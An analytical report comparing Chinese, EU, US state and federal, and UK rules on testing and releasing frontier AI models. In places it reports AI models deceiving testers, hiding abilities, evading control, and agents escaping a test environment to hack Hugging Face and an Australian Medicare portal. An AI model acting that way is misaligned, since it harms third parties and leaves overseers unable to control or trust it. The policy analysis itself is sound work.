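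Geopolitechs described version 1.0 as a governance "toolbox" and emphasised that TC260 had gathered views from across the AI community to make it practical and widely acceptable. This approach suits a fast-moving technology because TC260 can add a new risk within a year, as it did with agents, and companies can try out its advice before anyone makes it compulsory. The drawback is that the framework is voluntary, and the companies with the most to lose from a strict limit help to write it.

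The framework's advice can become firmer in stages. Tang Ning, of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, told CCTV News that industry bodies could bring users and security companies together to write group standards, some of which might become industry or national standards. A recommendation on testing might become a requirement this way. Until then, a regulator must rely on some other rule to punish a developer for a dangerous model.

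### The framework and the five questions

The framework is vague about which models it covers. The most relevant passage is in version 1.0, where TC260 proposed to "register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold". This resembles a law on frontier models because it would select systems by their power as well as their use. But TC260 gave no figure for the threshold and did not explain how to measure reasoning. It also proposed registering systems in certain industries, whatever their capacities. The grading principle in version 3.0 does not supply a figure either, since it refers only to setting, intelligence and scale. The framework's guidance does, however, extend to models still in development.

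Version 1.0 proposed a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". The passage does not specify whether testers should examine a model's answers or its ability to do harm. If the risk level determines the test, someone has to grade the model first, but a dangerous skill may be discovered only when someone tests for it. A developer that graded its model by its intended use could miss the skill. TC260's warning in version 3.0 about models that hide their "real abilities" shows that it understands why ability matters, but the warning does not specify what testers should measure.

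The framework is least definite about what result counts as too dangerous. Version 2.0's highest grade, "extremely serious risk", describes a risk in a given setting, and SESEC's account attaches no test result to it. The registration threshold in version 1.0 would not fill the gap, because a model with enormous computing and reasoning capacity could be safe to release, while a smaller model trained on biological data might be dangerous. Neither passage gives developers a line between acceptable and unacceptable hacking skill.

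Version 1.0 asked that registered systems "possess the safety protection capacity throughout the life cycle", from design to maintenance. Version 3.0 adds that measures should match the grade of risk and promises timely action against threats to "human survival and development". A developer could reasonably take this as advice to strengthen its safeguards. None of these passages calls for delaying a release or keeping the weights private if the safeguards prove inadequate, although whether to release the weights is the most important decision for an open-weight model.

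The last question is who must be told the result and who enforces the rule. Version 3.0's third principle calls for clear responsibilities and relies on "government oversight, industry self-regulation and public scrutiny". Li's account of company assessments, outside verification and spot checks makes this somewhat more concrete, and the framework does better here than on thresholds. But the principle sets no deadline for reporting a dangerous result and no penalty for concealing one. Wang Ruomeng went further in November 2026, saying that developers and operators would need to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative, according to 凤凰网. That was an announcement by the planning agency, and companies will have a duty to comply only when a binding rule sets out what they must report and to whom.

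## What Chinese law requires before a model reaches the public

Most of China's binding rules on AI apply when a company offers a service to the public. The central ones are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The measures were still the basis for filing in November 2026, according to the CAC's notice on newly filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

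### Whom the 2023 measures cover

The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. This includes offering a model through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The measures also cover foreign services, and if one breaks the rules, the CAC can have other authorities take technical measures against it.

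Article 2 exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The exemption has no upper limit on computing power or capability, so the most capable model in the country could stay outside the measures as long as its developer kept it in-house.

Of the services the measures cover, Article 17 requires only those with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to file. This condition had already appeared in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which cover news feeds and short-video apps, and in the 2023 rules on deepfakes, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview of China's AI rules by the law firm Han Kun.

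A general chatbot easily meets this condition because people can ask it about anything. But the condition is a poor guide to danger. A public website that designed proteins on request might significantly help someone make a biological weapon, yet have almost no influence on public opinion. Its operator would have to follow the rest of the measures but could argue that it didn't have to file.

The measures are binding but set no fines of their own. Article 21 leaves penalties to existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or if the case is serious, they order it to suspend the service. Prosecutors handle anything that amounts to a crime. For a company that depends on one chatbot for its revenue, a suspension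 could easily do more damage than a fine.

### How a company files

The measures require a security assessment but do not explain how to do one. TC260 supplied the details in February 2024 in a technical document on basic safety requirements, which CSET has translated. Companies that file are supposed to assess themselves against it and submit the report. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard usually known as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025, and keeps nearly all of the 2024 document's figures.

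The standard is formally only recommended, according to a compliance guide by Tech Jacks Solutions. But it was written to support filing, so a company that ignored it would have trouble showing the CAC that its service was safe.

A company that wants to launch a general chatbot must first check its training data. Before collecting text from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, it checks a random sample and must exclude the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It repeats this check after collection. Staff then read at least 4,000 random items from the full collection, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. Software checks at least another 10% of the data, of which at least 98% must be acceptable.

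The company also writes the questions used to test its model. The main question bank must have at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, with a minimum number for each risk. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the company chooses the topics of the other 870. It has to update the questions at least once a month. It also keeps a list of at least 10,000 forbidden or sensitive keywords, which it updates weekly.

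Next, staff put at least 1,000 of the questions to the model and judge the answers. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company repeats the test, using software to assess the answers. TC260's 2024 document called for two software runs, one using keywords and the other a trained classifier, and the 2025 standard merges them.

Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses to answer. One contains questions it should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, including some on China's political system, history and national heroes. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all.

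A model tested on the smallest permitted samples can pass even if it gives unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and answers 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. Those error rates may be tolerable for rude or biased output, but they would be far too high for instructions on making a pathogen, because someone seeking those instructions can repeat the request until the model answers.

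The last step is the assessment report. Under the 2024 document, the company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. For each provision, the assessor records whether the service conforms, does not conform or falls outside the provision, and attaches evidence. An in-house report must be signed by the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. Missing some requirements does not automatically lead to rejection. The company can report that it has met the requirements "partially" and explain how it plans to meet the rest.

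Providers file their models through their local cyberspace office. A company that only calls someone else's filed model through an API registers its product with the local office instead. The standard calls for providers to conduct another in-house assessment after an important update to the model.

Much less is public about the regulator's own tests. TC260 intended both documents to guide officials as well as companies, and Article 19 of the measures requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help. But neither document describes a test that officials run, and the CAC's notice gives totals but no test results. Officials may well be checking some models for hacking skills in private. If so, they have published no threshold for developers to plan for, and outsiders cannot know what happens to a model that exceeds one.

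### What the 31 risks are about

The list of risks is the same in both documents.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, promoting terrorism, pornography, harmful false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets | 20 |
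| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, harm to health, misuse of personal information | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, unhelpful answers | 20 |

By this count, 19 of the 31 risks concern content that is forbidden, discriminatory, wrong or useless. The other 12 concern the rights of people and businesses, and three of those mainly concern data (trade secrets, privacy and personal information). The list does not mention weapons, the ability to carry out cyberattacks, or AI acting outside human control.

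Some entries are broad enough that bomb-making instructions could count as promoting terrorism, endangering national security or "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". A careful company could devote all 50 of its questions on prohibited content to malware and nerve agents, but a company that devoted none to them could also comply.

Even the careful company would learn only how its model responds to those questions. The model from the earlier example, which can break into a hospital's network, would pass if it refused every request for malware.

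TC260 mentioned such dangers once in the 2024 document, in the general provisions of chapter 4. It told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. This list resembles what Western developers test for. But the assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so companies never had to show that they had followed these provisions.

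The 2025 standard omits the passage. While TC260 was expanding its treatment of weapons and loss of control in the voluntary framework, the standard that companies use for filing lost its only reference to them. This is weak evidence of a change in policy, because the drafters may have thought that a sentence with no test attached did not belong in a technical standard, or that the framework was now the proper place for it. But a company preparing to file in 2026 has less reason to think about these risks than one that filed in 2024.

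The standard did gain some security measures, including regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. These checks test for tampering and would not reveal a dangerous skill the model learned in ordinary training.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) takes a more hopeful view of the standard, arguing that its numerical thresholds show that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based AI safety standards". The thresholds do show that Chinese regulators are comfortable with exact pass marks, which many governments are not. But "capability-based" is a stretch, since every pass mark measures whether data or answers are acceptable. The paper itself concludes that current Chinese measures mainly target content and security harms rather than catastrophic risk.

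### Labels and companions

Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have had to carry visible or embedded identifiers, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). GB 45438-2025 specifies the format of visible labels and the fields for hidden metadata. The standard is mandatory, so penalties range from civil liability to prosecution. The 2023 measures also require labels on images and video, so omitting them can lead to the same warnings and suspension orders as other breaches.

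Labels are useful against faked videos and cloned voices, but they don't stop a model from helping someone break into a power company. Malicious code works just as well with a label, and the attacker can probably remove it.

Five agencies issued the newer rules on human-like companions on April 10, 2026, and the rules took effect on July 15. They cover services, such as virtual partners, that imitate a human personality and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the main duties as content requirements, safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for minors and elderly users.

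These rules are departmental measures that bind companies. Article 1, in the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), lists the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the regulation on protecting minors online among their legal bases. A provider that also violates one of these can be penalized under it. An AI companion service that uses generative AI also falls under the 2023 measures, which allow regulators to suspend a service.

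The companion measures come closest of all the binding rules to regulating a model's effect on people. Han Kun's *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026) describes them as part of a move beyond content compliance, towards the effects of AI on psychology, behaviour and relationships. Safety researchers also worry about a model's power to manipulate people. But the measures cover a service because it acts as a companion, so a highly persuasive model sold as a writing tool would normally be outside them.

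### The Cybersecurity Law and the agent guidelines

Lawmakers amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to add an article on AI, which took effect in January 2026. According to Zhang and colleagues, the article covers monitoring and assessing AI risks, security oversight, and support for using AI in cyber defence.

The article is legally binding, but it sets out tasks for the state and does not require developers to run any test or meet any limit. Developers therefore cannot breach it, and it carries no penalty. Because it puts AI risk assessment and security oversight into statute, it could give the CAC the legal basis it needs for new obligations. It is uncertain whether such general wording would support an order to withhold a model, and the government may prefer to settle the matter in its planned AI law.

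In May 2026, the CAC and other bodies issued joint guidelines on AI agents, separate from the ethics guidelines TC260 published that month. The joint guidelines address behaviour more directly than any of the binding rules. According to The Straits Times, they call on developers to get better at spotting when an agent misbehaves, stopping it and repairing the damage. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, and provide that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

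The newspaper's report uses the word "require" but mentions no penalty, and guidelines, unlike departmental measures, do not by themselves create legal duties. It is safest to treat these guidelines, like the framework, as a strong official expectation. They also cover how agents are managed in use, not the capabilities of the underlying model.

### Enforcement in numbers

By October 31, 2026, providers had filed 1,245 generative AI services with the CAC, and local offices had registered another 955 applications that call a filed model. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so in ten months filings grew by two-thirds and registrations more than doubled. The pace has picked up, with 133 new filings and 224 new registrations in September and October alone.

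These are counts of services, very few of which can involve a frontier model. The system is built to check large numbers of products against a common checklist, which is very different from spending weeks probing one exceptional model.

The CAC also pursues companies that skip the process. In April 2026 it began a national campaign against the misuse of AI, and failure to file or register was among the first targets. By early July, authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, according to a CAC announcement carried by Xinhua. That is over six times the number of services and applications on the two official lists four months later. The announcement does not break down the total, and "dealt with" could mean anything from ordering a fix to removing the product. Authorities also acted against some 26,000 accounts and took down nine open-source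 datasets.

The second phase targeted content involving false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. By September 2, authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of material and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua.

The CAC's account of the first phase mentions cyberattacks once, when it praises MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, for spotting and blocking people who used its AI to write viruses and phishing software. Under Article 14 of the 2023 measures, a provider that discovers a user doing something illegal must respond, for example by limiting or ending the service, and must keep records and report to the authorities. This is the clearest binding duty in the measures on dangerous misuse, but it applies only after the provider has discovered the illegal activity.

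Neither announcement mentions a model that authorities delayed or withdrew because of its capabilities. The CSET translators of the 2025 standard also wrote that it was unclear how enforceable its stricter parts were, given cut-throat competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

### What a developer may do without permission

Under the 2023 measures, a company can train a model of any size without telling the CAC, and it need not test the model. It can then use the model internally to write software, run experiments or help design its successor. If the model breaks into someone else's network, the ordinary law on hacking applies, but no filing rule requires anyone to check beforehand whether the model is capable of this.

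A company that plans to launch a model has some obligations during training. Article 7 requires providers to use data and base models from lawful sources and to respect copyright and personal information, and the security assessment covers the training data. A company that never launches the model does not need that assessment, but general data and privacy laws still apply.

Research ethics is the main exception. Ten agencies put measures on AI ethics review into effect in April 2026, which Han Kun describes as turning abstract principles into procedural requirements that authorities can check. A developer may therefore have to pass an ethics review for certain work even if the result is never released. But a review of a research plan cannot establish what the finished model will be able to do, so it cannot replace testing the model.

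Three other cases fall outside the filing rules or may do so. A company that offers its model only to users abroad is not serving the mainland public. Selling a model to a bank for back-office use may not count as serving the public either, although the definition of a provider includes those who offer services through APIs. Publishing a model's weights is the hardest case to classify, because the measures regulate the service of generating content, and a file that people download and run themselves is not obviously a service. Export controls and the registration of open releases are separate matters.

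### The five questions, put to the binding rules

Chinese law does well on enforcement. A regulator outside the company receives the assessment, can inspect the service and can order its suspension. Huawei's app store now checks whether generative AI apps have filed, so an unfiled product may have trouble reaching users. The law is weaker on reporting, because the measures require companies to report illegal content and illegal use but not the discovery that a model has acquired a dangerous skill.

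A chatbot cannot lawfully stay on the market if its provider has not made a required filing, which makes filing more like a licence than a notification. This matters much less for open-weight models, because a suspension order does not affect copies that have already been downloaded.

The rules apply to models used in public services that can influence opinion, regardless of computing power or any measure of ability. A modest chatbot for tourists may therefore have to file, while a far more capable model kept in a company's own data centre does not.

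The required tests cover a model's training data and answers. Chinese institutes also know how to test for dangerous skills. According to Zhang and colleagues, the state-affiliated research institute CAICT reported on fifteen code-writing models in November 2025 and rated two high-risk. One of its concerns was how often non-experts could use a model to produce complete attack code. The published filing requirements do not include a test like that.

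The standard sets exact figures for acceptable answers and refusals, but it has no capability threshold, meaning a level of skill in hacking, biology or autonomous action at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require evaluations of catastrophic risk. The filing system would be a convenient place to put them, since every major public chatbot already goes through it. It would still not cover models that stay in-house, and it might not cover weights that a developer publishes without running a service.

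## How the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom handle frontier capability

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. These laws require large developers to set their own limits and act on them, but none sets a maximum level of skill in hacking or biology. The US federal government and the UK have no such law and rely mostly on developers agreeing to let officials test their models.

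The table gives short answers to the five questions. California and New York share a column because their laws are nearly identical.

| | EU | California and New York | US federal government | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a model under the rule? | Training compute above 10^25 operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Training compute above 10^26 operations; most duties also depend on revenue | A classified benchmark of cyber abilities | The developer's agreement |
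| What must someone test? | Four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control | Whatever the developer's own policy describes | Nothing, unless the developer gives access | Nothing, unless the developer gives access |
| What result is too dangerous? | The developer decides, within a set structure | The developer decides | Classified | No legal threshold |
| What must then happen? | The developer must reduce the risk | The developer must do what its policy promises | Nothing under the June 2026 order | Nothing |
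| Who learns of it and enforces? | The Commission, which can fine developers and recall models | State offices; the attorney general can sue | National security agencies, without penalties | A state testing institute, without penalties |

### How a company safety framework works

A company safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing its models for dangerous capabilities and acting on the results. The US developer Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, according to Zhang and colleagues. By December 2025, twelve companies had one.

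Most of these policies consist of what the researcher Holden Karnofsky called "if-then commitments". If a model reaches a stated level of skill, the company must have stated safeguards in place. A company might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen needs filters on biology questions and much better protection against theft of its weights. It then tests each new model. If one reaches that level before the safeguards are ready, the policy may call for a pause.

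*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) breaks this down into measurable parts. The company should start from a risk tolerance, the probability and severity of harm it will accept. A "key risk indicator" then stands in for the risk, such as the share of test networks a model can break into. A "key control indicator" stands in for the safeguards, such as the share of malicious requests they block. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator has to reach its own. The company should also be able to explain why that combination keeps the remaining risk within its tolerance.

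These policies can change what a company does. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stricter protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold. This precaution is sensible when tests are unreliable.

But a company can rewrite its policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning roughly that one company's pause achieves little if its competitors carry on. The policy director of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worried that without clear thresholds the risk could rise gradually, with no single step causing alarm. Zhang and colleagues take the episode as an argument for putting such commitments into law.

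### What the 2025 study found

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded all twelve policies in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion, quoting its policy and giving their reasons.

Scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by using known methods. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%.

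No company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already listed. For loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.

The policies were also vague about the hardest decisions. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. Several companies measured the risk of a model against what competitors had already released. If every company did this, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

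The study graded written commitments, so an 18% score does not mean that a company does 18% of what it should. A company that tests thoroughly but writes little would score badly. The study also relied on judgement and compared the companies with industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. Vague commitments are still a serious problem for any law built on these policies, because a state can punish developers for breaking their promises only if the promises are specific enough to tell when they have been broken.

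### The EU's compute trigger and its safety duties

The EU's AI Act binds companies directly. As adopted in 2024, Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which may be long before release.

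Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A small model trained specifically on biological data might fall below a compute threshold, and better training methods allow developers to get more ability from the same compute. But developers can calculate the figure in advance, and it stays the same even if a model deliberately underperforms in tests.

Once a model poses systemic risk, Article 55 of the AI Act requires its developer to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, sets out the details. Zhang and colleagues explain that developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that do not sign must show compliance another way, so the Code has some force even though it is voluntary.

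The Code names four risks that need special attention: loss of control, sophisticated cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Before putting a model on the market, the developer must have a safety framework that divides each risk into tiers based on measurable capabilities. At least one tier has to describe abilities that no current model has, and the developer estimates when its models might surpass the highest tier. It also runs lighter tests at "trigger points", such as a certain amount of training compute or a change in who has access.

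The Code's fourth commitment is the closest any of these regimes comes to a general duty to hold back a dangerous model. Signatories agree to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The weakness is that developers make this finding themselves, using their own criteria. The Commission can dispute the finding, but developers do not need its approval before proceeding.

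The EU has tried to address the poor governance that Stelling and colleagues found. The Code's eighth commitment covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This could matter because a safety team without computing power cannot run many tests.

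The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. If a developer's model causes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer has two days to report it. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### EU enforcement so far

The obligations on developers applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, access models to evaluate them, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

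The Commission used these powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24 and notes that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the requests went to dozens of companies. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, so they were not limited to dangerous capabilities.

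These requests followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. In July, OpenAI's models left their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents.

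By late November, the Commission was still gathering information. It had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It had also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. The EU has yet to show that it will keep a powerful model off the market against its developer's wishes.

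It may also lack the staff to check the answers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The signatories support strict enforcement and have reason to stress its gaps, but their point about self-declaration follows from how the Code works.

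### California's SB 53

California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which has annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue.

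The law defines catastrophic risk much more precisely than China's framework. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of three things:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
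- It carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The wording on cyberattacks covers a model that attacks by itself but may not cover one that helps a person carry out an attack. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack has some human supervision, so it might fall outside the definition even if the damage runs into billions. The law sets no condition about human supervision for biological weapons, where expert-level assistance is enough.

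Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". It must describe how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply, and how they review the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. But the law does not specify the thresholds or the tests, so a developer with high thresholds and modest safeguards can comply by describing them honestly.

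When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It may remove details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. Chinese filing rules contain no comparable requirements.

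Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and includes loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent escaped from a test and hacked another company without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report it, unless the damage was enormous or the agent had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU's requirement to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days covers more of what happened in 2026.

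The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. Large developers can be fined for breaking their own safety frameworks as well as for failing to publish them. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. Smaller companies with frontier models have some duties to publish and report, but the penalty section does not cover them.

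SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from punishing employees who work on these risks for reporting serious dangers or violations to the authorities. This protection may be important, because outsiders would otherwise struggle to learn that a company had ignored its own test results.

The law does not let officials delay or block a release. An earlier version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the enacted text does not.

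### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. Its text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The period starts when they determine that an incident has happened or have facts supporting a reasonable belief that one has. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. Developers also have to describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds and safeguards, which might give the state stronger grounds to challenge a vague policy.

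The Act also prohibits large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. It need not describe what the model can do, so although the requirement resembles a licence, the state cannot use the statement to decide whether a model is safe enough. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed.

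New York may become stricter than California over time. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A separate New York State Senate bill would direct the Financial Services office to set minimum standards for company safety frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". Publishing a weak policy and following it would then no longer be enough to comply.

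Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers' compliance. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Auditors could catch a company that skips the tests it promised, but a compliance audit would not necessarily reveal that those tests were too easy.

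John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) defends this general approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The argument has some merit, since a legislature that had fixed a hacking threshold in 2024 would probably have chosen the wrong test. But it is a stronger argument against writing the details of a test into law than against requiring someone other than the developer to judge the result. A law could leave the tests to experts and still give a regulator the final decision.

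### The US federal government

The federal government has no law like California's. The executive order of June 2026 only invites developers of the most capable models to give the government early access. Early access gives officials a chance to find a dangerous skill while the developer can still act on it, but the order provides no penalty if the developer ignores their findings.

Yet that same month, the government used a different power, export controls, to restrict frontier models. On June 12, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

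This was a stronger intervention than anything the EU had done by late November. It shows that a government can take a model off the market without a law on catastrophic risk if the developer still controls the model. But a developer could not have looked up which capability would lead to a withdrawal or which safeguards would end it. An improvised power like this may work in an emergency, but it gives companies little guidance on what to test for, and officials could use it for reasons unrelated to safety.

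On September 29, executives of leading AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that the document encourages companies to have internal controls during training, a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and an external auditor who reports to an independent committee. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said this committee was each company's own board.

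Görgen objects that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but did not specify any. Whatever its moral weight, the commitment therefore fails the fifth question for a rule on capability.

An earlier incident shows why it matters who must be told about a problem. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not notify the Australian government until September 10, through a public mailbox, according to Görgen. A company that wanted to be open would presumably have called someone, and a legal deadline is meant to require notice when a company would prefer to wait.

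### The United Kingdom

The UK tests frontier models but does not license them. Its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, examines models for abilities such as hacking and helping with biological weapons. Developers give it access by agreement, in some cases before release. In November 2024, for example, the institute and its American counterpart published the results of joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards.

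This approach lets government experts test the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's summary. They can also change their tests as models improve, without waiting for new legislation. But if they find a dangerous capability, they can only advise the developer and the rest of the government. A developer can refuse access, or release the model despite a worrying result, without breaking any licensing law.

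### An open-weight model that can break into a company

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $2 billion has trained a general-purpose model using 2 × 10^26 operations. In the developer's own tests, the model repeatedly broke into a simulated company network with up-to-date software and active defenders. The developer plans to publish the weights next week, so that anyone in the EU, California or China can download them. The model usually refuses to hack when asked directly, but users could train this refusal away.

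**In the EU**, the developer should already have notified the Commission, because the model is well above the compute threshold. The Act relaxes some documentation duties for open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk. If the developer has signed the Code, it must compare the test results with the cyberattack tiers in its safety framework and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The model's refusals and any monitoring of users are not lasting safeguards, since neither survives the release of the weights. The developer might have to remove the dangerous skill or offer the model only through its own servers.

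The developer must also give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and its reasons for going ahead, but it does not need permission. If the Commission thinks the decision was wrong, it can evaluate the model, demand further safeguards or restrict the release, and a fine could reach $60 million (3% of turnover). But with 36 evaluators and a week before the release, the Commission might well act only after people had downloaded the weights.

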